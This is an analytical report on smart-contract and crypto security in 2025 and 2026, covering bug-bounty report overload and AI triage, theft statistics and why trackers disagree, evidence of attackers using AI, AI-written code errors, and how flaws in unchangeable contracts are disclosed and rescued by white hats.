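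HackerOne's report volume in the third quarter of 2026 was the highest in its history, 130% above the same quarter of 2025. Public programmes that cover open-source code have seen particularly high submission rates and more duplicates, because many people run similar AI tools over the same files. Most smart contract projects with a public bounty are in the same position. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*.

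Platforms have responded partly by restricting submissions or making them more costly. Immunefi limits how often newcomers can report, and Cantina takes a deposit. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme. The Ethereum Foundation requires researchers to destroy a small amount of ether with each submission.

Even a small fee can deter worthless reports because they have so little chance of success. If the fee were $20 and the reward $20,000, an unchecked report with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success would earn $10 on average, which is less than the fee. The fee would be trivial for a report with an even chance. It would do more harm in a competition. In the ENS contest, more than half of the participants would have earned less than the $40 fee for two reports, although most of them had found real flaws. Immunefi charges for reports in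 its competitions, where duplicates are common, so its fee may also discourage people whose findings are valid.

The second response is to let AI sort the reports. HackerOne's agents now close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that fall outside the rules, and process nearly half of all reports. Lee, a HackerOne executive, reports that the agents match or beat the company's human analysts on these simpler decisions. In October, about 2.4 times as many reports moved through triage as a year earlier, roughly in line with the growth in volume, and analysts validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Immunefi calls report overload an almost solved problem. HackerOne expects volume to keep rising and is adding both human staff and agents.

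### When software closes a real report

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a filter when few reports are real. If one report in twenty describes a real flaw, a filter that closes every report is right 95% of the time and misses every flaw. A project needs to know how many real reports the filter rejects. Neither HackerOne's comparison with its analysts nor HackenProof's figure of 70% of reports sorted without a human measures this.

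Elastic tested its own triage agent on 3,300 past reports. The agent's decisions matched human decisions 85% of the time, at a cost of about $2 per report. At the same rate, the 1,390 reports of early 2026 would produce roughly 210 disagreements. In some of these the person may have been wrong, and in others the agent may have accepted a worthless report, which wastes time but does little harm. The dangerous errors are rejections of real flaws. These are most likely where agents are weakest, such as on attacks that need several steps, and some of the largest DeFi thefts have been of that kind.

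Wrongly closing a report on a live contract leaves the flaw open. At least one outsider knows about it and has learned that reporting it earned nothing. The Plume competition's rules let researchers publish reports that the project has closed as invalid, so one mistaken decision could make an unrepaired flaw public. On HackerOne, any comment from the researcher on an automatically closed report returns it to a person. This is a sensible safeguard, but it only works if the researcher objects, and someone who has submitted reports to a dozen programmes may not.

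A precaution that takes less work is to have a person read every report that claims a critical flaw and includes a working proof of concept, whatever the agent's assessment. Agents tend to exaggerate severity, so many reports would claim a critical flaw, but software can first test whether the proofs work. A small team would then read far fewer reports than it receives, and most of its mistakes would concern minor flaws.

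Some projects have closed their bounty programmes instead. zkSecurity describes this as increasingly common but argues for sorting reports faster and improving incentives, because closing a programme also shuts out reports of flaws that every other defence has missed. A researcher who finds a critical flaw after the closure can still write to the team, but without a promise of payment.

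## Thefts in 2025 and 2026, and how many came from code flaws

From January to November 2026, thieves took $8.84 billion in 377 incidents, compared with $2.69 billion in 134 incidents in the same months of 2025. Immunefi derives these totals from DefiLlama's list of thefts. Flaws in smart contracts caused about half of the 2026 incidents but about 5% of the losses. Attackers took most of the money, about $7.3 billion, by getting control of private keys (the secret codes that authorise payments from an account) or of the computer systems around them. Contract audits and bug bounties offer little protection against these attacks.

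### How one theft changes the percentages

More than $6.3 billion of the $7.3 billion was stolen from the crypto exchange Binance in a single theft on 29 October 2026. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters account published by AsiaOne, reports that hackers spent months breaking into Binance engineers' computers, using a tampered software tool and a fake job interview. They then used one engineer's computer and another's stolen credentials to send the money out of Binance's wallets.

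*Binance attackers used fake job interviews* (Moon, 2026) puts the loss from the Binance theft at $6.34 billion, of which Binance says about $2.85 billion has been frozen. The analytics firm TRM Labs says the weak point was the system that authorises withdrawals (BNN Bloomberg, *Gone in 20 minutes*, 2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Five per cent of $8.84 billion is about $440 million. Without Binance, the year's losses come to about $2.54 billion, and $440 million is about 17% of that.

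| Route | Losses | Share of total | Share without Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | 83% | about 40% |
| Contract flaws | $440 million | 5% | about 17% |
| Everything else | $1.1 billion | 12% | about 43% |

The last row probably consists mostly of phishing (tricking people into handing over money or access), fraud and thefts of unclear cause.

The 2025 total includes about $1.5 billion stolen from another exchange, Bybit, where attackers deceived the people who approved transfers. Total losses more than tripled between the two periods, but without Bybit and Binance they roughly doubled, from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

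### Four large thefts from DeFi projects

A rounding flaw cost Balancer $128 million in November 2025. The project had deployed the flawed code on several blockchains, and the attacker exploited it on six of them, according to Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*.

Truebit, a much smaller project, lost about $26 million in January 2026 to an arithmetic error in old code. Cheng and colleagues later used its contract in their tests.

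Drift, an exchange on Solana, lost $285 million on 1 April 2026. The attackers spent months posing as a trading firm to trick employees into authorising malicious transactions, and then emptied the exchange in about 12 minutes, according to The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026). Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) adds that Drift enforced no delay between approval and execution, and that a delay might have given the team time to stop the theft.

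KelpDAO lost $292 million on 18 April. Moving its token between blockchains required confirmation from only one verifier, a service that confirms such transfers. The attackers got false confirmations accepted, so KelpDAO's bridge released unbacked tokens. They borrowed against these tokens on Aave, which was left with bad debts of $177 million according to Hacken, or up to $230 million according to Immunefi. Aave's depositors withdrew roughly $9 billion in two days. Most of the bad debt is already included in the $292 million, so adding the two sums would count it twice.

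Investigators attribute both April thefts to North Korean groups. Some suspect that AI helped, but Hacken found no forensic proof of AI use in any theft that quarter.

Hacken, a security firm that sells audits, attributes both losses to people and infrastructure, and says a conventional code audit would not have caught either. That seems right for Drift, where attackers misused real approvals. KelpDAO is harder to classify. Its contracts worked as written, but relying on one verifier was a design choice that a reviewer could have questioned. Hacken attributes $87.7 million of the second quarter's $764 million in losses, or about 11%, to contract flaws. Counting KelpDAO as a contract flaw would raise the share to about 50%.

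Most thefts through contract flaws were far smaller. Hacken lists 44 in the second quarter, with an average loss of about $2 million. The largest, at Rhea Finance, cost $18.4 million. The next largest was from an automated trading program, whose operator reported a $15 million loss, though the independently verified loss was about $7.5 million.

Some of the stolen money was in contracts that projects had already replaced. Thieves took $4 million from replaced contracts at Aztec, $2.1 million at Thetanuts and $1.34 million at Raydium. When a project moves to a new version, its audits, monitoring and bounty usually move too, but the old contract keeps running and may still hold deposits. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), a half-yearly report by another security firm, finds that a growing proportion of the contracts attacked through code flaws are more than a year old.

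### More thefts, and smaller ones

From January to November, the median loss in DefiLlama's data was about $811,000 in 2025 and about $400,000 in 2026. The change was clearest in November, when the number of thefts listed rose from 14 in 2025 to 50 in 2026. But those 50 thefts took about $107 million in total, less than the Balancer theft alone took in November 2025.

A median can fall without any theft getting smaller if a tracker starts recording more minor thefts. Better recording may explain some of the change, but it can't explain all of it. Half of the 377 incidents in 2026, about 188, cost $400,000 or more. DefiLlama lists only 134 incidents of any size for the same months of 2025, and trackers are unlikely to have missed many thefts of $400,000 or more.

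The size of the increase is less certain. CertiK counted 345 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 344 in the first half of 2026, but phishing cases fell from 132 to 63, so all other incidents rose 32%, from 213 to 281. DefiLlama's count nearly tripled. CertiK already recorded many small thefts in 2025, so its count should be less affected by improvements in recording. The periods differ, though, and CertiK's non-phishing count may include frauds that DefiLlama leaves out.

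The blockchain security firm Blockaid reports the steepest increase. According to Unchained (2026), the firm verified 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025. That implies about 62 incidents in 2025, less than half the number DefiLlama lists for the first eleven months. Blockaid must have missed many thefts that year, so its growth figure is weak evidence of how much thefts increased.

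Total losses from contract flaws do not appear to have risen as the incidents multiplied. Immunefi attributes 89% of the $680 million in DeFi losses in 2025, or about $605 million, to flaws in the projects' own logic. The comparable figure for the first eleven months of 2026 is about $440 million, though the two categories may not match exactly. Hacken also reports a fall, from $263 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $87.7 million a year later.

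Losses may be lower partly because there was less to steal. The value held in DeFi fell from roughly $130 billion in the spring of 2026 to about $84 billion at the end of October. Thefts from contracts that hold less money also lower the median loss. Cheaper searches for flaws would have a similar effect, because they make small contracts worth attacking. The loss figures cannot separate the two explanations.

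### Why the trackers disagree

The published totals for the first half of 2026 look far apart:

| Tracker | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 344 | $1.316 billion |
| Hacken (two quarters added together) | not given here | $1.247 billion |
| Blockaid | 212 | about $1.1 billion |
| Immunefi | 207 | $972 million |

Most of the difference between the trackers' loss totals comes from phishing. CertiK's total is $949 million without its 63 phishing cases, which were worth $366 million. Hacken's is $965 million without a $282 million phishing theft from one person's wallet. Both are within 3% of Immunefi's $972 million, as reported by The Block, so the three trackers agree that hacking losses in the first half of 2026 were a little under $1 billion.

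Even without phishing, CertiK counts 281 incidents, 74 more than Immunefi. The extra incidents must be small, since they add almost nothing to the total. CertiK's median loss was only $138,703. By contrast, *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares audit findings with 218 thefts from January 2022 to March 2026 that totaled $7.76 billion, an average of about $36 million each. That selection suits a study of major failures, but it would miss nearly all the small thefts that have become more common.

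Trackers also disagree on what counts as a crypto theft. For November 2026, CertiK counted $268.2 million in 63 incidents, according to *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026). The security firm PeckShield counted $268.8 million in 64 hacks, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). Both totals include about $133 million stolen from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French bank. The thieves took the money from the bank itself and reportedly converted it into cryptocurrency afterwards, according to TechRadar's *French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa hit in cyberattack*. Without the bank theft, CertiK's total is $135.2 million, much closer to DefiLlama's $107 million.

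Including the bank also distorts CertiK's breakdown by cause. CertiK attributes $207.6 million of November's losses to 11 wallet compromises, and the bank must be among them because CertiK's other categories are too small to include a $133 million theft. The other ten cost about $75 million, an average of $7.5 million instead of the $18.9 million that Rivas calculates. CertiK's half-year report attributes the $444 million lost through wallet compromises mainly to Drift and KelpDAO, but those two thefts total about $576 million, so at least one of them must be partly or wholly in another category.

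Hacken reports that losses rose 58% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but the rise depends on counting the Drift theft of 1 April in the second quarter. Hacken had included the theft in its first-quarter report before moving it. If it were still counted in the first quarter, losses would have fallen by about 38%.

In its comparison of blockchains, Immunefi assigns the full loss from a theft to every chain affected, because users on each were exposed. Adding up the chain totals would count the $128 million Balancer theft as $768 million. Immunefi warns readers about this and counts the theft once in its industry total.

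The percentages for contract flaws are the hardest to compare, because each depends on which other thefts are in the total:

| Source and period | Share of incidents | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi, DeFi projects only, 2025 | not given here | 89% |
| CertiK, first half of 2026 | 59% | 12% |
| Hacken, second quarter of 2026 | 66% | 11% |
| CertiK, November 2026 | 54% | 8% |
| DefiLlama, January to November 2026 | about half | about 5% |

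Immunefi's figure of 89% for the share of losses caused by contract flaws leaves out exchanges, which lost more than $1.8 billion in 2025. With exchanges included, the share falls to about 24%. Leaving out exchanges doesn't fully explain why Immunefi's figure is higher than the others, though. DeFi projects accounted for $751 million of the $764 million in losses that Hacken counted in the second quarter of 2026, but contract flaws caused only about 12% of those DeFi losses, because the large thefts from Drift and KelpDAO had other causes. With those two thefts, DeFi projects lost more in that quarter than in all of 2025, although mostly not through their code. Immunefi's conclusion that DeFi is getting safer rests on data up to the end of 2025, so it needs revising.

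The share of incidents is much steadier, between about half and two thirds in the four 2026 counts, because a single theft of any size barely changes it. It reflects how often people exploit faulty contracts better than the share of losses does, but it gives a $10,000 theft the same weight as Balancer's.

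## How to tell whether an attacker used AI

During 2026, thieves robbed more smart contracts, and AI agents became much better at robbing them in tests. The agents' improvement may explain the increase in thefts, but a blockchain records only the theft, so evidence about the thief's methods must come from other sources.

Two thirds of the people who report flaws in WordPress plugins say AI helped them, and thieves probably use AI about as often as honest researchers do. A thief who asked a chatbot a question has therefore done nothing unusual. It matters more whether the theft would have happened without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the difference AI makes "uplift" and judges it by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

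### Confessions, company logs and traces in code

A confession or a court record would be the best evidence, though a confession would need checking because a defendant may gain by blaming AI. Police who seized a thief's computer might find conversations with a model, failed attempts and the time each one took. No such record of a smart contract theft appears to be public. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, says in Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) that AI use is hard to prove, so she looks for changes in attackers' behaviour instead.

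The model provider's logs are nearly as good. The provider can see what a user asked for and what the model supplied, so it can sometimes judge whether the user could have done the work without the model. Anthropic (2025) concluded that one malware developer could not have built the main parts of a working program without Claude.

The reports that AI companies publish on misuse have not described a comparable case involving a smart contract. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage, data theft followed by extortion, and a network of fake dating apps. None of its cyber or fraud cases is a theft through a contract flaw. The closest is a group of extortionists who used a stolen key to Claude and probed a blockchain identity service, among other targets.

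One of these extortionists also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. The flaws were in ordinary software, but the case shows that the same person can both report flaws and steal.

OpenAI has published cases more closely linked to cryptocurrency. *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes accounts with possible ties to North Korea, whose users sought help with phishing cryptocurrency investors and breaking into computers remotely. The model either refused or gave them no new capability. In another case, users asked for help with cryptocurrency wallets, and the company again found no new capability. The misuse that AI companies have documented therefore resembles thefts like Drift's, where attackers deceived employees, more than it resembles contract exploits.

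The lack of a smart contract case is weak evidence that thieves don't use these models. Anthropic picked cases that were notable and new, and a routine $50,000 theft might be neither. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 covered only those with enough detail to assess. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so no company sees the whole operation. Attackers also use stolen API keys, so their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. A model running on the thief's own computer leaves no log with any company.

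A company may also be unable to recognise the theft in its own logs, because a thief's conversation with a model can be identical to an auditor's until the thief takes real money.

The blockchain records which contract was robbed and when, so an AI company could search its logs for anyone who had studied that contract in the days before the theft. If the contract was obscure, a match would be strong evidence, but it could still point to the wrong person. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues' agents found a flaw four days before an unknown thief exploited it, so this search would have led to the researchers.

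Traces in the attack code are weaker evidence. Programmers sometimes recognise AI-written code by its comments and naming, but compiling a contract removes most of these. Rekt's *Truebit* reports that the code used to attack the project Truebit still had a function called "Attack", but a model, a person or the writer of a tutorial might choose that name. The quality of the code is also weak evidence, because Anthropic finds that sophistication no longer shows who is behind an operation, and a novice with a good agent may produce a polished exploit.

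Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that he would like standard logs of what agents do (*Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*). Such logs would help when thieves rent agents from a company, but thieves who run their own agents have no reason to keep logs.

### Are thieves returning to old contracts?

Because there is so little evidence about individual thefts, investigators look for patterns across many, and the most useful is the age of the contracts attacked. CertiK counted 73 thefts through code flaws in the first half of 2026 from contracts that had been live for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025. Newson thinks the rise suggests that AI lets attackers examine far more code than before.

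The comparison needs two corrections, because one figure covers six months and the other twelve, and because thefts through code flaws rose in general. CertiK counted 240 such thefts in 2025, and CertiK (2026) counted 204 in the first half of 2026. Halving the 2025 figures makes the periods comparable:

| Thefts through code flaws | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
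| Contracts at least a year old | 22.5 | 73 | 3.2 |
| Newer contracts | 97.5 | 131 | 1.3 |
| All contracts | 120 | 204 | 1.7 |

General growth in thefts explains only part of the rise in thefts from old contracts. Thefts from old contracts grew 3.2-fold while thefts from all contracts grew 1.7-fold, so the share from old contracts rose from 19% to 36%. If that share had stayed at 19%, thieves would have robbed about 38 old contracts in the first half of 2026, 35 fewer than they did.

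An average over 2025 doesn't show when the rise began, which may have been late that year. But even if all 45 thefts had happened in the second half of 2025, 73 would still be a 62% increase.

The number of old contracts grows every year because contracts stay on the chain after people stop using them. This growth cannot explain much of the change either, because the number of old contracts worth robbing would have had to triple within about a year, while the total value held in DeFi was falling.

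Copied code is a better alternative explanation. Developers often reuse one another's contracts, so a thief who finds a flaw in one can steal from the copies too, and each theft counts as a separate incident. CertiK's figures don't show how many different flaws lie behind the 73 thefts. The *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) by Beosin, another security firm, lists 33 thefts from outdated contracts on Binance Smart Chain, with losses from $10,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Beosin attributes them to AI tools that scan old contracts in bulk, but a person working through a list of copies would leave much the same record.

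Public catalogues of past thefts, such as DefiHackLabs, could have the same effect. They show how an attack worked, so a thief can write an ordinary script that looks for the same mistake elsewhere. However, copied code, catalogues and scripts all already existed in 2025, so they help to explain why old contracts are vulnerable, but not why thefts from them tripled, unless many more people began to exploit them.

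Imitation could explain such a change. After someone took $26 million from Truebit's five-year-old contract in January, the researcher William Li said that old contracts were becoming more popular with attackers. News of one large theft may have led other thieves to target old code, with or without AI.

The best argument that AI contributed to the thefts is that the number of honest researchers who found critical vulnerabilities on Immunefi nearly doubled over the same period. They had little reason to imitate thieves, and better tools would explain both the increase in their number and the rise in thefts from old contracts. AI also makes the other methods easier, since an agent can read the catalogue, find the copies and write the script. It probably accounts for part of the rise in thefts, but nobody can yet say how much.

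CertiK could narrow the estimate by publishing monthly figures and the number of distinct flaws. If most of the 73 thefts repeated flaws already catalogued, scripts would be enough to explain them. If most involved flaws specific to one contract, someone must have read each contract closely, which AI has made much easier. This test would tend to understate the use of AI, because agents also find familiar flaws. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn argues in DL News that AI does more damage simply by finding old kinds of flaw faster.

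### Unverified contracts and identical attempts

A second pattern is theft from contracts without published source code. The analytics firm Chainalysis traced at least $36.7 million in thefts over six months to such contracts, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Chainalysis links the thefts to language models, which can read the output of decompilers (programs that turn bytecode back into readable code). Analyzing one contract used to take a skilled person days, but attackers can now analyze many with little human effort.

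That account describes well what is possible, but the sum is poor evidence that it happened. It comes from only four thefts, with $26.2 million taken from Truebit and about $10.5 million from the other three combined. Without a matching figure for an earlier period, nobody can tell whether such thefts have increased. Four is also far fewer than the 204 code-flaw thefts that CertiK counted in the first half of 2026, although Chainalysis may have missed others. Skilled people were already using decompilers on contracts before language models could help them.

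White hats can't easily read unverified contracts, and some of the robbed projects had excluded these contracts from their bounty programmes, so thieves faced less competition to find the flaws, whether or not they used AI.

The third pattern is identical exploit attempts on many contracts at once. Ajayi told DL News that his firm, Hacken, sees such attempts, and that attackers probe thousands of contracts within minutes. He called this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance".

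His phrase covers both explanations, but the details fit a script better. An agent that examined each contract would probably adapt its attack to the code, while a script repeats the same steps on every contract. Probing 3,000 contracts with an agent would also cost about $3,700, at the $1.22 per contract that Xiao and colleagues paid in October 2025, while a simple script would cost almost nothing. An agent may well have written the script, but we can't tell from the attempts.

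Evidence that is consistent with AI use may barely change the probability that an attacker used it. As an invented example, suppose half of all thefts involve AI, and a pattern appears in 80% of thefts with AI and 60% of those without it. Seeing the pattern raises the probability of AI use from 50% to only 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). To be convincing, a pattern has to be rare in thefts without AI.

### Truebit and Secret Network

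Experts connect the Truebit theft with AI more often than any other. Urrutia called it a likely but unconfirmed candidate because the thief exploited a pricing flaw in an old contract, the kind of target that AI makes cheaper to find. DL News reported that some DeFi developers also blamed AI for attacks on older projects. Truebit referred to "one or more malicious actors" in a statement quoted by The Record.

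The evidence that the thief was searching systematically is stronger. Twelve days earlier, the same address had taken 5 ether from a project called Sparkle. Chainalysis concludes that the thief was "methodically searching" both verified and unverified contracts and moved from small targets to a large one. Analysts also traced the thief's funding back to November, which suggests weeks of preparation. A patient person with ordinary tools could have done all of this, so it doesn't show that the thief used AI.

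Urrutia's reasoning could also become circular. People suspect AI in the Truebit theft because the contract was old, and then cite thefts from old contracts as a sign of AI. The theft almost certainly is one of CertiK's 73 and makes up most of Chainalysis's $36.7 million, so these three pieces of evidence overlap.

Cheng and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's models make it less likely that an agent using a then publicly available Claude model carried out the Truebit theft alone. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did as well on Truebit's contract as Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released both models after the theft. The thief could have used another company's model, or found the flaw personally and had a weaker model help with the code.

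The evidence is weaker still for Secret Network, a blockchain project that lost $4.7 million through its bridge. Its team blamed AI and proposed moving the project's token to another blockchain, Arbitrum, partly because of the growing risk. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the theft to attackers with AI tools. It gives only the general reason that AI has made old code easier to analyse and exploit, and cites no log, trace or statement from the attackers.

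That summary is machine-written, and its headline presents the team's plausible suspicion as fact. The team may be right, but it also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a powerful new threat is easier to defend to token holders than an old flaw that nobody fixed. A researcher who used the database to count AI thefts would include Secret Network based on the team's opinion.

### Flaws that AI wrote

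AI can also cause a loss by writing the faulty code. In February 2026 Moonwell, a DeFi lender, lost $1.78 million after Claude Opus 4.6 helped write code for its price oracle, the component that supplies asset prices to its lending contracts. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, the error priced the cbETH token far below its value. Loans secured with cbETH then seemed to lack enough collateral, so the contract let other people take the collateral at the wrong price.

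The evidence of AI use is much better for Moonwell than for Truebit. Software teams keep a history of who changed what, and developers have less reason than thieves to hide their tools. It is harder to say how much the AI contributed to the loss, because a human developer could have made the same error, according to the database, and someone at Moonwell had to approve the code. Once the wrong price was live, people could profit from it without an agent.

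A count of thieves who used AI should therefore exclude Moonwell, although the OECD's database labels both Moonwell and Secret Network as AI incidents. A team worried about flaws written by AI should review and test its new code more carefully, but one worried about flaws found by AI also has to re-examine code it deployed years ago.

A contract's age helps separate the two effects. The old contracts in CertiK's count went live before mid-2025, many of them probably before AI agents wrote much contract code, and Truebit's dates from 2021. Faulty AI-written code therefore can't explain much of the rise in thefts from old contracts, though it could explain part of the smaller rise among newer ones.

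### The dispute over whether DeFi is safe

In April 2026 thieves took about $630 million in crypto. In May Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, declared all of DeFi unsafe, arguing that AI coding agents were becoming "superhuman" at finding flaws (Mahasenan, 2026, *AI Hacking Fears Shake Confidence in DeFi Security*). Gerrit Hall, a co-founder of the security company Firepan, advised people to stop using DeFi. OpenZeppelin, where Aráoz no longer worked, publicly distanced itself from his remarks and said it would continue to support DeFi with AI-assisted defences. The company makes its money from DeFi projects.

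The April losses are weak evidence for Aráoz's argument. More than 90% of the money was stolen from Drift and KelpDAO, and neither theft depended on the kind of coding error an agent finds by reading a contract. The reasoning about what agents can do may be sound, but it needs support from other thefts.

By July, more people held the opposite view. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called the fear of a "hackpocalypse" a false alarm. Qureshi pointed out that thieves were taking less money per month than before, even with April included, and that the median theft was getting smaller. Dragonfly's business gives Qureshi a reason to be optimistic, but anyone can check both claims.

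CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) gives monthly figures up to 21 November 2026. It counts more incidents than CertiK's half-yearly reports and covers every type of theft. Its adjusted losses exclude frozen or returned money. The last column below also leaves out the two largest thefts, from Bybit and Binance.

| Monthly average | Incidents | Adjusted losses | Without Bybit and Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
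| January to June 2025 | 71 | $454 million | about $210 million |
| July to October 2025 | 60 | $162 million | $162 million |
| January to June 2026 | 68 | $221 million | $221 million |
| July to October 2026 | 88 | $1.15 billion | about $280 million |

Qureshi's claim about monthly losses held in the first half of 2026 only because the Bybit theft had inflated the 2025 figure. It failed after October, when the Binance theft made 2026 the worse year by a wide margin. Even without that theft, adjusted losses from July to October were about 70% higher than in the same months of 2025. The claim about the median has held up, since the median theft in DefiLlama's records for January to November fell by about half.

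Adjusted losses fell from $569.7 million in April to $65.7 million in May, but the number of incidents barely changed, from 73 to 72. By September and October, there were 96 incidents a month.

The argument about AI depends on how many contracts thieves robbed through code flaws. CertiK counted an average of 34 such thefts a month in the first half of the year. Its dashboard lists 49 "exploits" in October, but that category evidently includes the Binance theft, so it is not limited to flaws in contract code. In November, code flaws accounted for 54% of 63 incidents, or about 34 again. These numbers don't show a steady climb since the summer, although thefts remain well above the 2025 rate of 20 a month.

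Losses through contract flaws also suggest that Aráoz overstated the danger to DeFi as a whole. By the end of November, thieves had taken $440 million through such flaws, roughly a third to a half of one per cent of the money held in DeFi. The risk is probably much higher than that average for people with money in a small, old contract. The figure also covers only past thefts, while Aráoz was warning about what better agents would do.

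Ajayi takes a position between the two. He told Cointelegraph that stolen keys, weak infrastructure and human error still cause most losses, and that the incident data does not yet support the hype. He expects that later data will, because agents are improving quickly. The figures since July fit his account of losses so far.

Immunefi appears to have taken both sides of the dispute. Its chief executive spoke of a "vulnerability apocalypse" caused by AI models, while its research described DeFi as getting safer. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), Immunefi counted more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year, but put DeFi losses 74% below their 2022 peak. If that figure compares six months of 2026 with all of 2022, losses at an annual rate were only about 48% below the peak.

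Both statements can be true, because a vulnerability does no harm if someone reports and fixes it in time. Later data support the chief executive's statement, since researchers found about six times as many critical vulnerabilities through Immunefi in November 2026 as a year earlier.

Most of the losses in 2026 came from the attack on Binance. According to the published accounts, those thieves did not need to find a flaw in any smart contract. The headline of Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) nonetheless connects the year's rise in thefts with AI.

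## How a vulnerability is disclosed when the code cannot be changed

A researcher who finds a flaw in a smart contract before thieves do has to get the money to safety without revealing the flaw to them. For ordinary software, researchers follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw to the developers privately, give them a set time to repair it, and then publish the details. Publication lets users judge their own risk and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. The deadline puts pressure on companies that would otherwise ignore the report, because researchers publish even if the flaw has not been repaired.

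Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has a strict disclosure policy. From 2021 until November 2026, it gave developers up to 90 days to release a repair, and then gave users 30 more days to install it before publishing details of the flaw (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

### Where the routine fails

Someone has to receive the report. A bounty programme provides a contact, but many contracts have no such programme, and an owner who uses a pseudonym may leave no email address. A researcher can send the owner a message in a blockchain transaction, but anyone can read the message unless the researcher encrypts it.

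If a contract has neither a proxy nor an emergency stop, its developers cannot change or pause the code. They can only ask depositors to withdraw, and thieves can infer from that request that something is wrong.

When a team can repair the code, the repair can reveal the flaw. Attackers with language models now work out flaws from repairs so quickly that Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they do so with no delay. On a blockchain, the repaired code is public as soon as the team deploys it, and anyone can compare it with the old version. Some projects delay every upgrade by a day or more so that depositors can leave if they dislike the change. Hacken thought such a delay might have saved Drift, but the delay also gives thieves time to study a repair before it takes effect.

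A team that points its proxy at a repaired contract protects every user at once, whereas users of a browser stay exposed until they install the update. The fix does not protect other projects that copied the code. The attack on Balancer in November 2025 also hit BEX, an exchange on the Berachain blockchain that used a copy of Balancer's code.

Publishing the flaw is the most dangerous step, because a thief who reads about it may need only one transaction to steal the deposits, and Ethereum processes new transactions about every 12 seconds. Depositors who read the same warning would have to withdraw their money before the thief acts.

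Even a partial announcement can reveal too much. In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would try naming the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This reveals little about a flaw in a browser with millions of lines of code, but a contract may have only a few hundred, and an agent can read them all in minutes. OpenAI warns in its plan for critical flaws that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

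### What happened to the two flaws from the 2025 scan

Most of these failures occurred in the disclosure of the two flaws that Xiao and colleagues found with AI agents in October 2025. The developers of the first contract had left contact information in its source code but did not answer, so the researchers contacted the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit organisation that helps crypto projects during attacks. An anonymous white hat rescued all the money at risk while the researchers and SEAL were still coordinating.

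The other contract collected trading fees for people who had launched tokens. The researchers had no way to reach its developer, and a thief took about $1,000 in fees four days after the agents found the flaw.

The white hat and the thief almost certainly found the flaws independently of the researchers. The researchers had tested their exploits only on simulated chains, so nobody could have copied them from a public ledger, and the researchers did not publish their account until December.

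Both flaws therefore had a second finder within about two months. In the RAND data on conventional software that Oyama and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days. At that rate, the chance that both flaws would have one is less than one in 10,000, so the RAND figure can't apply to contracts like these.

Two cases are too few to estimate the new rate of rediscovery, and they were probably easy ones, since two models each found both flaws in a single attempt. The Zcash error, by contrast, seems to have gone unnoticed for four years. Others will probably find a flaw sooner if current models can find it easily, so a researcher who found one with a widely available model should expect others to find it too.

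A 90-day wait would have protected neither contract, and a seven-day wait would have been too long for the second. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped either, because there was nobody to pressure. Protecting the money required someone with the ability and the legal right to move it immediately. The researchers' decision not to touch live contracts cost the owners about $1,000, but it would have been much harder to defend if the contract had held $10 million.

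### Rescues by white hats

White hats carry out many of their rescues during an attack. On some blockchains, pending transactions are public, so a white hat can spot the thief's transaction and submit a competing one with a higher fee. If the network processes the white hat's transaction first, it moves the funds out of the contract before the thief can take them.

In August 2022, people using more than 300 addresses took over $186 million from the Nomad bridge in a few hours. Some were white hats who took money to protect it. Early members of the Security Alliance (SEAL) helped Nomad recover $38.8 million from them, according to its *Safe Harbor* (2024).

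Security Alliance's *Whitehat Rescues* lists 24 rescues between April 2022 and November 2025, worth $77.7 million in total. Nomad accounts for $33 million of that at the token prices Security Alliance used. One pseudonymous operator, 0xc0ffeebabe, carried out 10 of the 24. On the day of the Balancer theft, white hats saved about $16.7 million, $12.9 million of it from BEX.

These sums are small compared with the thefts. Attackers took about $605 million through flaws in DeFi projects' own logic in 2025 alone. SEAL also says that its emergency line and other white hats have helped recover more than $150 million from live attacks. That is nearly twice the total on its list, and it may include other kinds of help.

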